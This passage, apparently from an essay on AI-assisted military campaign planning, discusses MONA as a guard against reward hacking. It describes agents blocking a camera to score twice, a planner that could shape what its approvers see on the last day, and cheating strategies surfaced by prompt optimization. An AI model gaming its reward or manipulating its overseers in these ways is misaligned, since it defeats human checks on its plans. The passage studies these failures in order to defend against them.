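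A compromise would let the planner optimize over $M$ further steps before the approval applies. In simplified notation, it maximizes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{M}\gamma^k r^I_{t+k} + r^A_{t+M+1}$$

A staff might set $M$ so that the sum covers the war, and ask people to judge only the situation at the ceasefire. This would give the peace some weight with far fewer judgments. But the planner could then spend the whole war arranging what the approvers see on the last day, and longer horizons led to the blocked camera.

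The number of judgments required is a serious obstacle. One version of Camera Dropbox took about a million training steps. A person judging one action a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to cover them, so developers would probably train a second model to imitate the approvers.

Heath (2026) tried this on the same board in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval never did this and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best run with a learned approver also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath points out that a planner that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to cheat. The run lasted only 1,536 steps, so longer training might produce better performance or more cheating.

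A planner trained with MONA also misses good plans that its approvers can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could learn such a move. A war planner might find that an early retreat leads to a quick settlement, but it would receive no credit unless the approvers understood why. Letting the planner explain its proposals could help, but it risks rewarding explanations for being persuasive.

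Another way to make strategies easier to follow is to improve a language model by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its parameters, as in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026). The resulting instructions described cheating strategies in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behavior and preserved its legitimate gains. If a planner's instructions included "reduce patrols before the ceasefire count", an officer could find the line and remove it.

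In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and recommended better monitoring first. That advice quickly became outdated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that cheating has become more sophisticated as models have improved and now includes coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed.

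### Deference to machine advice

Human approval is useful only if the approvers sometimes refuse. Denzel's team used language models, including Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, for real campaign planning. Denzel reports seeing staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision, and calls the willingness to say no the scarcest resource in a headquarters. The speed of the tools also threatens to leave too little time for judgment.

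Denzel's own team did object when the models repeatedly produced tidy descriptions of the command's mission that each distorted one of its roles. The planners compared where the descriptions failed and advised the commander to keep three separate roles. Denzel recommends that staffs always present an AI-generated proposal with an analysis of where it fails. For a campaign plan, that analysis could start with the first year after the ceasefire.

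This is one practitioner's testimony and does not show how often people defer to the machine. The July 2025 wargame, in which an officer defended a flawed plan because the machine had approved it, is also a single case. But both accounts suggest the same mechanism, that a well-presented plan can discourage people from checking it.

Armies had a version of this problem before AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) recounts how American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths to win the approval of superiors who measured progress by the body count. Gallitelli cites a historical study that found only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. The military evidently kept using it despite knowing it was misleading.

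A staff can measure in peacetime how much its approvers defer to a plan's combat score. It could include plans with a serious postwar flaw, such as a water system that fails in the second month, among those it sends for approval. Half of the approvers would see a high combat score next to each flawed plan, and the other half would see no score. If the first group approves more of the flawed plans, the score is influencing how it judges the plans' postwar effects.
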